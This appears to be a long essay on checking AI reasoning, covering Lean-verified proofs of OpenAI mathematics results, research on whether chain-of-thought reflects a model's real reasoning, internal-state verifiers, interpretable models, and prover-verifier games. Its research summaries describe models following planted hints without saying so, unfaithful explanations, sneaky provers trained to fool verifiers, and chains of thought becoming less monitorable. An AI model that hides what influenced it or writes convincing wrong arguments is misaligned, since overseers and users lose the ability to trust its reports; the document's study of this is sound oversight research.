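The first errors came to light within a day. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and revised 14 more. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of the withdrawn manuscripts and a construction that the other two relied on. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit at OpenAI with finding the error, while Infobae's later article credits outside experts. If someone had translated the faulty argument into Lean step by step, the kernel would have rejected the step with the wrong sign.

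Checking the rest by hand is slow. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field, and only one had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be right or repairable, but thinks some of the proofs without Lean versions contain errors, possibly serious ones. Alex Townsend of Cornell University said OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first. That would have been a sensible way to use a verifier with limited coverage, since OpenAI could have released the other results as conjectures or held them back until someone checked them.

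### When the proof and the paper differ

A valid Lean proof accompanying a manuscript does not guarantee that the kernel has checked the manuscript's own argument, even when the theorem is translated correctly. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show this with an example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They asked GPT-6 Astra to translate a proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* ≥ −1. The proof wrongly factorized the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which equals −1 at *x* = 0, where the original expression equals 1. The model returned a valid Lean proof based on the correct factorization, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), so Lean verified the theorem even though the written proof was wrong.

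This is likely to happen when a developer tells a model to keep revising a translation until Lean accepts it. If the written argument contains an error, a faithful translation will never pass, so the model can succeed only by finding a different argument.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in a much more important proof. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem that asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. The company published a paper and a Lean proof. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the model took about 88 hours to find the solution and 17 more to formalize and verify it.

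One estimate in the paper bounds the size of a function and its first *m* derivatives using *m* + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest result in the Lean code needs *m* + 5, so it is weaker. For another estimate, the Lean code proves a different bound by a different method. Bastounis and colleagues say that the Lean proof doesn't show the paper to be right, though they don't claim that the paper is wrong.

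How much this matters depends on what a reader wants to rely on. Hansen himself thinks the Lean code contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. Someone who needs only the final theorem can use the Lean version, but a mathematician who wants to reuse the estimate with *m* + 4 derivatives has to check the paper's argument by hand.

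Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing, because some ambiguities depend on problems that no computer can solve. This limits the translation of all possible texts, but a careful reader can still compare one paper with its Lean version. Bastounis and colleagues did this and describe the work as very time-consuming.

A formal proof also has to be published before outsiders can benefit from it. In late October, OpenAI said its model had proved part of another Millennium Prize problem, the existence of Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. The Hindustan Times article reports that OpenAI has kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. Other mathematicians can't check it until the committee releases it.

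## Whether the displayed reasoning is the real reasoning

The Lean proof that accompanied OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper did not always follow the paper's argument, but Lean could still check the proof, which it cannot do for reasoning written in prose. A reasoning model writes out its working, called a chain of thought, before it answers, and an LLM judge may do the same before its verdict. The network's internal calculations produce both this text and the answer. The text may likewise not describe those calculations, although readers naturally assume it shows how the model reached its answer. For example, a judge could mark an essay down because of its layout and then write that the argument was weak.

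Readable reasons are therefore not enough to make a verdict inspectable. The judge may have reached its verdict for other reasons, so refuting the stated ones may leave the real ones unchallenged. Even when a reader confirms the stated reasons, they learn little about how the judge will treat the next case.

### Hints that go unmentioned

The standard test of faithfulness uses a planted hint. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint towards a different option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably changed its answer, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint. Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Chen and colleagues (2025) ran tests of this kind and found that models often followed the hint without mentioning it.

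Newer models still do this, though how often depends on which text the reader sees. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) tested 12 open-weight models that write their working separately from the visible answer. In 55.4% of the 10,506 cases where a misleading hint influenced the answer, the models acknowledged the hint in the working but not in the visible answer. In another 11.8%, they acknowledged it in neither. Someone who read only the visible answers would have missed the hint's influence in about two-thirds of these cases.

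Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test wrongly classifies incomplete accounts as unfaithful. A network spreads its computation over billions of numbers, so any account a few sentences long has to leave something out. *LLMs Think with DAGs* (2026) makes the compatible point that several different texts can be faithful to the same internal structure.

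Zaman and Srivastava reproduced the usual result. With three small models and three types of hint, at least 80% of the chains that led to the hinted answer failed the test. They then gave the failed chains two other tests. In one, they replaced the whole chain with three dots and counted the chain as faithful if the answer changed. In many settings, more than 20% of the failed chains passed, and in one setting 60% did. In the other, they made the model unlearn one step at a time and checked whether the answer changed. At least half of the chains from Llama 3.2 3B passed, although this test works only where the model gives the same answer with and without its chain.

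They also sampled many chains for each question and kept the *n* chains that ended in the hinted answer. If *c* of these mention the hint, the chance of finding at least one mention among *k* chains is

faithful@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. For Gemma 3 4B and the professor hint, this came close to 0.9 at *k* = 16. Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as a sign that the shorter record was merely incomplete. This seems to be the weakest part of their case. A model that mentions the hint in one chain out of ten would score about 0.8 at *k* = 16, and a user normally sees only one chain. They anticipate the objection and point out that the small models' scores hardly rose for hints hidden in metadata or formatting. But a mention rate close to zero would produce the same flat curve.

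Their causal test is more convincing. Let *x* be the question and *x*ₕ the question with the hint, let *c* and *c*ₕ now stand for the chains the model writes for each, and let *p* be the probability of the hinted answer. The hint can work directly or through the chain:

direct effect = average of *p*(*x*ₕ, *c*) − *p*(*x*, *c*)

indirect effect = average of *p*(*x*, *c*ₕ) − *p*(*x*, *c*)

To measure the indirect effect, the researchers remove the hint from the question but keep the chain that the model wrote under its influence. With the professor hint, all three small models showed an indirect effect on all three sets of questions. The chains therefore influenced the answers, rather than just being added afterward, even though they never mentioned the hint.

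That is less reassuring for someone who has to rely on the text. Suppose the parent asking about the child's syrup adds that a neighbour gave her son 5.4 ml. The model might assume a strength of 250 mg per 5 ml because that gives 5.4 ml, and then write out the calculation. The calculation affects the answer, but it hides the neighbour's influence.

Some chains of reasoning contribute very little to the final answer. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) took one mathematics problem that a model got wrong and traced the answer back through the model. Most of the influence came from built-in biases, especially from the marker that opens the input, and hardly any came from the written reasoning.

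### How much a single step matters

One such case doesn't show how often written steps make no difference. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* offers a way to measure this. Suppose a model has written its working as far as some point *s*. *V*(*s*) is the probability that it will reach a particular final answer if it continues from there, and *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the probability if it first writes the step *a*. The importance of the step is the difference:

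*A*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*)

To estimate these probabilities, the researchers had the model continue 50 times from each point and counted how often it reached its original answer.

In one response to a competition geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the set-up and should check again. That step did not change the probability of its final answer. Later it wrote, in much the same tone, that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. This time it found a wrong sign, and the probability rose from about 52% to 94%, so *A* was 0.42. A reader could not tell from the wording of the two steps which one mattered.

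The researchers then tested whether language models could identify the important steps from the text. They counted a step as important if they were at least 95% sure that it changed the probability by more than 0.1. Only 1.8% of steps in the main test qualified. Judges ranked the steps, and their score averaged the precision of their choices down the ranking. Guessing would score about 0.02. Even a perfect judge would score below 1 because 50 continuations give only an estimate, so the researchers calculated a noise ceiling by checking how well half of the continuations predicted the result from the other half. The best untrained judge, Qwen3.6-27B, scored about one-ninth of the ceiling on the main test and one-sixth on a separate set of problems.

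Training helped mostly on responses that ended in a wrong answer, where the trained critics scored 0.28–0.30 against a ceiling of about 0.6. On responses that ended in a correct answer, they scored only 0.065–0.10 against a similar ceiling. Of the 0.5% of steps that each critic ranked highest, 55–60% were important in the wrong responses but only 8–16% in the correct ones.

Even the better result may overstate the critics' ability, because in wrong responses the important step is often the one where the model states its final answer, which is easy to spot. All the judges and critics were open models of at most 32 billion parameters, and a frontier model might do better. But the largest critics did hardly better than the smallest, which suggests that the information they need is largely missing from the text.

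The same measure shows that a chain of thought can pass the hint test by mentioning the hint without measurably affecting the decision. The researchers gave Qwen3-1.7B 100 stories about personal conflicts and asked who was in the wrong, with and without a hint. Without the hint, 58% of the responses contained at least one important step, compared with only 15% with it. In the other 85%, no step made a measurable difference, including any step that mentioned the hint.

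A step's importance to the model's answer is separate from its validity, however. A strong model may evaluate a logical expression correctly from any point in its working, so every step has an importance of zero even though the argument needs them all. A judge that can't tell which steps influenced the model may still be able to tell which ones are wrong. The result is therefore a much weaker objection to checking a chain of thought as an argument than to reading it as an explanation of the model.

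### Looking inside the model

If the text doesn't show how a model reached its answer, a verifier could examine the model's internal calculations instead. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for this, Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV), tested on Llama 3.1 8B.

CRV first replaces parts of the model with transcoders, which are trained to do roughly the same job using a small number of active features at a time. People can often attach a meaning to a feature, such as multiplication. For each reasoning step, CRV then traces which words and features influenced the output and maps these influences in an attribution graph. It reduces the graph to statistics, such as how many features are active and how densely they are connected. A classifier trained on correct and incorrect steps uses these statistics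 to predict whether a new step is correct.

The table gives CRV's scores on logical expressions, arithmetic and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. A score is the probability that CRV rates a randomly chosen wrong step as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Trained on | Logic | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
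| Arithmetic | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| GSM8K | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| All three | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| Best alternative method | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.63 |

CRV beat every alternative when Zhao and colleagues trained and tested it on the same kind of problem. When they trained it on one kind and tested it on another, it usually did worse than the best alternative, and twice did worse than guessing. Training on all three kinds together largely solved this, but a developer would still need labelled examples of every kind of reasoning the model might do.

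CRV's scores are also too low for people to rely on it alone. To catch 95% of the wrong steps on GSM8K, it would have to flag about 80% of the right ones. Zhao and colleagues say the method takes too much computation for practical use and present it as a scientific instrument.

These results also do not show that CRV is better than a judge that reads the text. The main comparison did not include an LLM judge, only methods that used the model's output probabilities or internal states. On GSM8K, an LLM judge labelled the steps as correct or incorrect, and the researchers reviewed only a subset by hand, so a high score there largely means agreement with a text-based judge.

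CRV is more useful for finding why a step went wrong. Asked to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model correctly added 5 and 9 but then multiplied 14 by 7 instead of adding 7. CRV flagged the step, and the graph showed a highly active feature associated with multiplication. When the researchers switched that feature off, the model added 14 and 7 and got the right answer, 147. They also corrected an error by strengthening a feature. These interventions are good evidence of what caused particular mistakes, but there are only a few of them.

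*CodeCircuit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to code. On lines of Python, Java and C++ written by Gemma 2 2B and labelled by GPT-4o, it scored 0.80, 0.68 and 0.72 respectively, while the best alternatives scored 0.51–0.59. A classifier trained on one language scored only 0.53–0.62 on another. He and colleagues call this robust generalisation, which seems too strong. They advise using the method to supplement human review and software testing. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) reports a related pattern in models answering questions from retrieved documents. The graphs behind correct answers were deep and densely connected, while those behind wrong answers were shallow and sparse.

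A less demanding approach is to train a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal state directly. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) found that a probe could predict from the first step whether the reasoning would succeed, with a score of 0.79. A classifier that read the text of the same step scored about 0.2 lower. The gap suggests that the model's internal state contains information about its errors that is missing from the text, though part of the gap may exist because the text classifier used only word frequencies.

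*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) used a stronger text classifier, based on eleven features such as sentence length and how often the model backtracked. On whole solutions to hard mathematics problems, the classifier scored 0.77–0.78, while the probe scored 0.81. At least in this test, most of what the probe could detect was also available from the text.

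Subhnil and colleagues' other results show that a probe's output is hard to interpret. Some wrong solutions fail at a single step, after which the model can no longer recover, while others remain recoverable to the end. One probe tended to rate the first kind as more likely to be correct than the second, and another probe, trained differently on the same internal states, tended to do the opposite. No single probe was better at locating the step where a solution became unrecoverable than a rule that always picked the same fraction of the way through. The researchers caution that their labels for this step are noisy, so a better probe may still be possible.

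Probes transfer between tasks somewhat better than CRV does, but not well. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes on 25 reasoning tasks and tested each one on the others. The probes scored above chance in 587 of 600 pairings, but their average score was only 0.62–0.65 when the two tasks involved different types of reasoning. In *PAIR* (2026), methods that used the model's attention patterns (how strongly it draws on earlier parts of the text) transferred better than probes of its internal states.

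None of these classifiers lets a user check a verdict by inspecting how it was reached. Rerunning CRV, like rerunning an LLM judge, only produces another score. The graph statistics don't help either, since the evidence that 7 × 14 was the wrong thing to calculate is the rule about brackets, not a sparse graph. CRV also analyses the version of the model with transcoders, which only approximates the original. Its graphs can give a developer an idea to test, as the multiplication feature did. But a user who needs to know whether a step is right can only rely on CRV's measured error rate, because its judgement is opaque.

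### Checking the process or checking the claim

When a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, developers can try to make the stated reasoning faithful, or they can check the model's claim in a way that doesn't depend on how the model reached it.

*Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) takes the first approach. It trains a model to write its solution as a graph of operations, which a program then executes. For the syrup, the graph might multiply 18 by 15, divide by 250 and multiply by 5. The answer is whatever the program returns, so the stated steps produce it. On arithmetic and graph-building tasks, this training made models more accurate than training them to imitate example graphs did.

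This guarantees only the link between the graph and the answer. The model may still have chosen 250 because it had already settled on 5.4 ml, and the graph wouldn't show that. Many tasks also can't be written as a series of operations. A developer could instead train models to mention whatever influenced them, but Zaman and Srivastava note that it is unclear whether such training generalises, because the tests so far closely resemble the training examples. A readable chain of thought also may not remain informative as models improve. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought had become less monitorable.

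The second approach avoids the problem wherever independent evidence, such as a proof or certificate, can settle the claim, even if the reasons were made up afterwards. *Can LLMs Reason Like Automated Theorem Provers for Rust Verification?* (2026) starts from programs that an automatic solver has already verified, but whose verification is hard for people to read. A language model rewrites the solver's reasoning as explicit steps, and a program called Verus checks them. If Verus accepts the steps, they support the claim whether or not they match the solver's search.

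Theoria's rewriter produces its record after the solver has answered, so the record may not reflect how the solver reached its answer. That would be a serious fault in an explanation of the solver, but it matters much less for an argument that others can check on its merits. In an everyday argument, too, how someone reached a conclusion matters much less for the parts a reader can check.

When a model makes a claim about its own reasoning, checking its output is not enough. Suppose a model writes a program with a security flaw and says the flaw was a mistake. Anyone can confirm the flaw, but the same flaw would be there if the model had introduced it deliberately. The model's account of its intentions is reliable only to the extent that it faithfully reflects its reasoning. Similarly, a bank's model may reject a loan application and give low income as the reason. Even if the applicant's income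 is low, that doesn't show whether the model would have approved a similar applicant from another neighbourhood.

If a model predicts that a patient's cancer will return within a year, the doctor may have to wait the full year to find out whether it was right. The doctor can confirm the facts the model cites, such as the size of the tumour, but those facts rarely settle whether the cancer will return. Confidence in the prediction has to come mostly from the model's record, which is evidence about the process that actually made the predictions, even if the model's explanations describe a different one. In the earlier example of the toxic factory, if the model had relied on the patient's address but listed only symptoms, the doctor could have confirmed every symptom and still missed the error, so a convincing but unfaithful explanation would have been worse than no explanation.

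In such cases people need evidence about the process, but they don't have to rely on the model's own account. An auditor could submit the same patient's details with a different address and see whether the diagnosis changes. If it does, the address influenced the diagnosis, whatever reasons the model gave. This test uses the same method as the hint experiment, and anyone with access to the model can repeat it. Zaman and Srivastava likewise point out that researchers can already measure a factor's influence, and sometimes reduce it, once they know which factor to look for. But the auditor has to suspect the address before thinking to change it.

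## What transparency costs in accuracy, and when the cost is worth paying

If a model that diagnoses cancer were a short list of rules, an auditor could read them and see whether any used the patient's address, even without suspecting this beforehand. Many developers don't try to build such models because they expect them to be less accurate.

Transparency can reduce accuracy in three ways. A model that is simple enough to read may predict less well than a complex one. A model trained to write answers that others can check may solve fewer problems. A verifier that requires checkable reasons may reject correct answers because their reasons don't fit the expected form. The evidence and remedies differ for each, though people often treat them as a single trade-off.

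### Breiman's dilemma and Rudin's reply

In *Statistical Modeling* (2001), the statistician Leo Breiman described two cultures among people who analyse data. One assumes that a particular random process generated the data and tries to estimate it. The other treats the process as unknown and looks for any algorithm that predicts well. Breiman thought statisticians relied far too much on the first approach. He also thought that simplicity and accuracy conflict, so choosing a model that people can understand means accepting worse predictions.

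Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that this trade-off is necessary. Her claim is mainly about structured data with meaningful features, that is, tables whose columns record recognisable things such as age or number of previous arrests. She argues that a short list of rules often predicts about as well as a neural network on such data. She accepts that some high-stakes problem may need an opaque model, but says she has not yet come across such a problem.

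Her best-known example is predicting whether someone will be arrested again within two years of leaving jail. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use for bail and parole decisions, needs more than 130 pieces of information. An algorithm called CORELS produced a model with only three rules. This model predicts an arrest if the person is a man aged 18–20, is aged 21–23 with two or three previous offences, or has more than three previous offences. On data from Broward County, Florida, the two models had similar rates of false positives and false negatives.

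This comparison is weaker evidence against the trade-off than it looks. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin thinks people could understand it if the company published it. The comparison therefore shows that courts gain no accuracy from a secret model, but it doesn't show that complex models in general have no advantage. Rudin has better evidence from a credit-scoring competition that FICO ran in 2018. The organisers asked for an opaque model with an explanation added afterwards, but interpretable models predicted defaults just as well.

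A model with many inputs also gives people more chances to make mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, 73% of forms with 130 entries will have at least one mistake, compared with 3% of forms with three entries.

CORELS puts an explicit price on complexity. It looks for the list of rules that minimises

share of training cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Finding the best list of rules is computationally hard. Older algorithms add one condition at a time and may use 200 conditions where five would do, so poor search methods explain part of the apparent loss of accuracy from simplicity. Rudin doubts that it is fair to compare a 1984 decision-tree algorithm with a 2018 neural network and blame the difference on interpretability.

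Interpretability can even improve accuracy. Rudin worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Because the team could interpret the results, they found faults in the data and false assumptions about how it was generated. Correcting these improved the predictions far more than changing the algorithm did, and the most accurate models they found were simple. A benchmark with fixed data can't measure this benefit because it doesn't allow such corrections.

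### Why a simple model may be among the good ones

Rudin's explanation starts from another of Breiman's observations, that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the 1950 film in which characters give contradictory accounts of one incident, and used it to question statisticians who claimed to have found the process behind their data. Rudin sees it as a reason to expect that a simple model will be accurate enough.

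The Rashomon set contains every model whose error is close to the lowest achievable. If *F* is a class of models, *f*\* is the best of them and θ is the extra error that the user will tolerate, the set is

*R*(θ) = {*f* in *F* : error(*f*) ≤ error(*f*\*) + θ}

*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) argues that a large set of good models should contain simple ones. Suppose that every complex model has a simple model within a distance δ of it, so that their predictions are nearly the same. If several good complex models are more than 2δ apart from one another, each must have a different simple model nearby. So there are at least as many good simple models as there are complex models spaced this way, provided that a model within δ of a good one is still good enough. A larger set has room for more complex models spaced this far apart.

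The argument assumes that simple models can closely approximate complex ones. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) proves the result only under assumptions of this kind, and Rudin says only that a large set of good models "probably" contains an interpretable one. A developer can't list every good model to see how large the set is, but Rudin suggests that it may well be large if very different algorithms perform about equally well on the same data.

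*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) argues that noise, meaning uncertainty in the outcomes, leads to large sets of models that are nearly as good as the best one. If 60% of people with a certain age and criminal record are arrested again, a model that knows only their age and record can't be right about more than 60% of them, however complex it is. If it seems to do better on the training data, it has learned chance patterns that won't recur. When analysts notice this, they switch to a simpler class of models, where a larger fraction are nearly as good as the best one. But noise isn't the only possible cause. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) points out that almost any method also does well on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits with very little noise.

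### What recent comparisons found

Studies that measured the trade-off between transparency and accuracy have found a small loss of accuracy or none. The trade-off is still a common assumption, and the survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) presents it as the general pattern across types of model.

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025) evaluated generalized additive models in *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*. These models give each feature its own curve and add up the results, so a reader can see how the prediction changes with age, for example. Point scores such as the Alvarado score for appendicitis are simple models of this kind. Other researchers have described the study's results as strong evidence against the trade-off between performance and interpretability.

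*Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) reviews two earlier studies. One found that opaque combinations of models were more accurate than decision trees and rule lists on 16 biological and pharmaceutical classification tasks, but only by a limited margin. The other, on public-policy problems, found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability.

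The choice of interpretable method also matters. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 methods on 216 real datasets. Two were consistently among the best at predicting numbers: explainable boosting machines (a type of additive model) and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula. No method was reliably better than the others at predicting categories, and the dataset's characteristics were little help in predicting which would do best. A developer who gets poor results from one interpretable classifier should therefore try others before giving up on interpretability.

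Billa and colleagues didn't include opaque models, so their study can't show how much less accurate interpretable models are. They do report an "interpretability tax" in training time, because methods that search for the simplest model take much longer to train.

Opaque models have also improved since Rudin's paper. *TabArena* (2025) compared 16 models on 51 tabular-data tasks. Neural networks and pretrained models matched or beat gradient-boosted decision trees, which combine many small trees and have long been a standard opaque method for tables. A study that found interpretable models as accurate as boosted trees could therefore understate the current accuracy gap between interpretable and opaque models.

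Some of the same advances may help interpretable models. *XNNTab* (2025) presents a neural network designed to be interpretable. The network was more accurate than conventional interpretable models on nearly every dataset tested, which suggests that those models did lose some accuracy. It matched the opaque models on two datasets but scored lower than TabR, one of the strongest, on two others. These comparisons are rough because the scores for TabR and several other models came from papers that used different training procedures.

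On tabular data, the loss in accuracy is often small, and a developer can measure it by training both kinds of model. Rudin suggests requiring organisations that introduce opaque models to report how accurate interpretable ones are. She also proposes banning opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable one performs as well. The reporting requirement seems easier to enforce, and it would let a hospital or court decide whether the extra accuracy is worth having.

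### How far this applies to language models

Rudin's argument applies directly when someone uses a language model to make a prediction from a few known facts. If a bank uses one to assess loan applications based on income, debts and repayment history, an additive model might do just as well. The bank should test that before working out how to verify the language model's reasoning.

The Rashomon argument is much weaker for open-ended reasoning. A graduate-level chemistry question does not come as a table of features, and its answer is not noisy, since chemistry determines it. More importantly, nobody knows of a class of simple models that can closely approximate a language model on such questions. Without one, the argument gives no reason to expect that a good simple model exists.

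Rudin's work on images suggests a partial solution. Her colleagues added a layer to a neural network that compares parts of a photograph with typical examples from the training data, such as the head or feathers of a particular bird. The network identifies the bird by adding up these similarities, so the comparisons it displays are the ones it uses. The modified network was about as accurate as the original. But it learns how to measure similarity from data, so a user can see which parts were matched but not why they were rated as similar.

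PolicyGuard divides the work in a similar way. To decide on a contract, it has a language model answer narrow questions, then computes the decision from the answers. It was more accurate than a single verdict from a model, so transparency did not reduce accuracy in that case.

Most verifiers of language models have a harder task because they have to justify an answer the model has already given. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* warns that explaining a model someone has already chosen generally involves a trade-off, whereas fitting a new model to noisy data need not. The alternative is to train the language model to write answers that are easier to check.

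### Training a model to be checkable

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues tested whether solutions that a small model can judge reliably are also easier for people to judge. They trained two models from the GPT-4 family against each other on school mathematics problems. A prover wrote solutions, and a verifier estimated whether they were correct. In the main experiment, the verifier was about a thousandth of the prover's size.

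The prover's prompt assigned it one of two roles. In both, it had to write solutions that the verifier would find convincing, but the solutions had to be correct in the "helpful" role and wrong in the "sneaky" role. In the version that worked best, the reward depended on *V*, the verifier's score for a solution minus its average score for a batch of solutions to the same problem.

| Solution | Reward as helpful prover | Reward as sneaky prover |
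|---|---|---|
| Correct, score above average | *V* | −*V* |
| Wrong, score above average | −*V* | *V* |
| Any other | −1 | −1 |

In each round of training, the researchers first trained the verifier on a balanced mixture of correct and wrong solutions from earlier provers, then trained the prover against it. Both models started afresh each round, but the verifier's examples included the tricks that earlier sneaky provers had found. Later sneaky provers generally needed more training to fool the verifier.

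Kirchner and colleagues prove that an idealised version of this game has a stable outcome exactly when the helpful prover always writes correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and the verifier rejects every wrong solution. The proof assumes that a prover can be any function from problems to solutions, so the result may not hold for real neural networks. In practice, the verifier's size mattered a great deal. When the verifier was a ten-thousandth of the prover's size, training was unstable and the solutions degenerated into repetitive nonsense. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool, and the solutions were again hard to read. Poorly chosen training settings might explain some of these failures.

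The researchers tested whether the solutions were easier for people to check by giving 75 contractors 45 seconds per solution to decide whether it was correct, and collected 15,983 judgements. They compared the helpful prover with a model trained only to get the right answer. That model's solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. The contractors judged them more slowly and less accurately than the untrained model's. The helpful prover's solutions became easier to judge over the rounds, until they were as easy as the untrained model's. By then, far more of them were correct than the untrained model's.

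The test left out problems whose sampled solutions were all correct or all wrong, about a third of the problems in each round, so it provides little evidence about very easy or very hard ones. Kirchner and colleagues also report that people found it harder to spot the mistakes in later sneaky solutions, but this comes from a pilot study with only ten contractors. The contractors saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the result.

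*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the helpful prover was 60% accurate, compared with 80% for the model trained only for correctness, a loss called the legibility tax.

Lowering accuracy from 80% to 60% to make solutions legible is hard to justify, because it doubles the number of wrong answers from 20 to 40 in every 100. Suppose readers catch 30% of the wrong answers when the solutions are hard to follow, which leaves 14 undetected. With legible solutions, they would have to catch more than 65% to leave fewer than 14, and they would still have only 60 correct answers instead of 80.

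Kirchner and colleagues think they may have overstated the loss of accuracy, because the prover had to find the answer and explain it clearly in the same text. People usually work on scrap paper before writing out a clean solution. The researchers suggest training a second model to rewrite the first model's working clearly. This would also avoid putting pressure on that working, since such pressure might teach the first model to hide its intentions.

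### Solving first and translating afterwards

Kim and Lee first trained a solver only to get correct answers, then trained a translator to rewrite its solutions for a small verifier. A sneaky translator was given the correct answer and the task of writing convincing solutions that ended in a wrong one. They tested the models on 1,024 school mathematics problems.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
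| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Single prover, close to Kirchner and colleagues' method | 22.3% |

The translator reduced accuracy very little, by about one problem compared with the solver alone. Training made this almost inevitable, because it penalised the translator for changing the solver's answer. The translator gave the same answer as the solver 99.8% of the time. Kim and Lee call this faithfulness, but it concerns only the final answer, and the translated steps may have little to do with how the solver reached it.

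The study provides much less evidence that the translations are easier to check. They became shorter and more structured, and the sneaky translator needed longer to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first. Kim and Lee didn't test the translations on people.

The 22.3% for the single prover probably exaggerates the legibility tax. That prover had to write its proof without reasoning through the problem first, and Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could be another main cause of its low score. The models were also small and old. The solver, a seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, scored 57.0%, below even the 60% that Kirchner and colleagues' legible prover reached on a similar test.

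A translator that keeps every answer also keeps the wrong ones, which are 43% of the total here, and rewriting them clearly could make them more convincing. Kim and Lee recognise in their proof that when the solver is wrong, the honest translator has the same task as the sneaky one, which is to get the verifier to accept a wrong answer. In the experiments, they changed the reward to penalise unusually convincing translations of wrong answers. However, the translator isn't told which answers are wrong, so the penalty can help only if it learns to recognise weak arguments.

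### Correct answers that go unused

Theoria also solves the problem first and rewrites the argument afterwards, so it doesn't make the solver less accurate. It declines an answer if the rewritten argument doesn't pass. On the 185 expert questions, Theoria declined 80 answers, and Saldivar and Slivinski found that 58 of those were correct.

When the two verifiers accepted the same number of answers, requiring a record made almost no difference to how many correct ones went unused. The 105 answers that the GPT-5.5 judge scored highest included 98 of the solver's 155 correct answers. This opaque judge therefore left out 57 correct answers, compared with 58 for the verifier that required a record, so it would be misleading to attribute all 58 to inspectability.

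The difference is larger when the opaque judge can choose how many answers to accept, as when Claude Opus accepted 38 more correct answers than Theoria and 5 more wrong ones. If a wrong answer does harm *L* and withholding a correct one does harm *D*, then Theoria is the better choice only if

5*L* > 38*D*

A wrong answer therefore has to do at least 7.6 times as much harm as a missing one. That may be true of a drug dose but probably not of a homework question.

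A developer who wants fewer errors could also make the opaque judge stricter. Keeping only the 105 answers that Opus scored highest, instead of all those it accepted, would lose about six correct answers for each error avoided, slightly better than the ratio for Theoria. The comparison is rough because the two sets of Opus results came from different instructions.

An opaque score is also easier to adjust, because a developer can lower the cut-off to accept more answers. Theoria has no cut-off, since a record either passes or fails.

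Combining verifiers can recover a few correct answers. Saldivar and Slivinski accepted every answer that at least two of Theoria and the two opaque judges had accepted, and got 102 correct and 7 wrong. That is four more correct answers than the GPT-5.5 judge had at 105 acceptances, with the same number of errors. But only the two opaque judges accepted some of these answers, so those answers have no approved record for a reader to check.

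### How many errors reviewers must catch

When Theoria and the GPT-5.5 judge each accepted 105 answers, 9 of Theoria's were wrong and 7 of the judge's were. If these figures are typical, the inspectable record is worth having only if people use it to find some of the remaining errors.

Suppose reviewers read every record and catch a share *q* of the wrong answers, at a cost of *r* per answer. An error that gets through costs *L*. The record is better than the opaque judge without review when

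9(1 − *q*)*L* + 105*r* < 7*L*

Solving for *q* gives

*q* > 2/9 + 105*r*/(9*L*)

If review costs almost nothing, reviewers have to catch just over 2/9 (22%) of the errors to offset the two extra ones. The required share increases with the cost of review.

| Cost of an error compared with one review | Share of errors that reviewers must catch |
|---|---|
| 1,000 times | 23% |
| 100 times | 34% |
| 50 times | 46% |
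| 20 times | 81% |
| 15 times | 100% |

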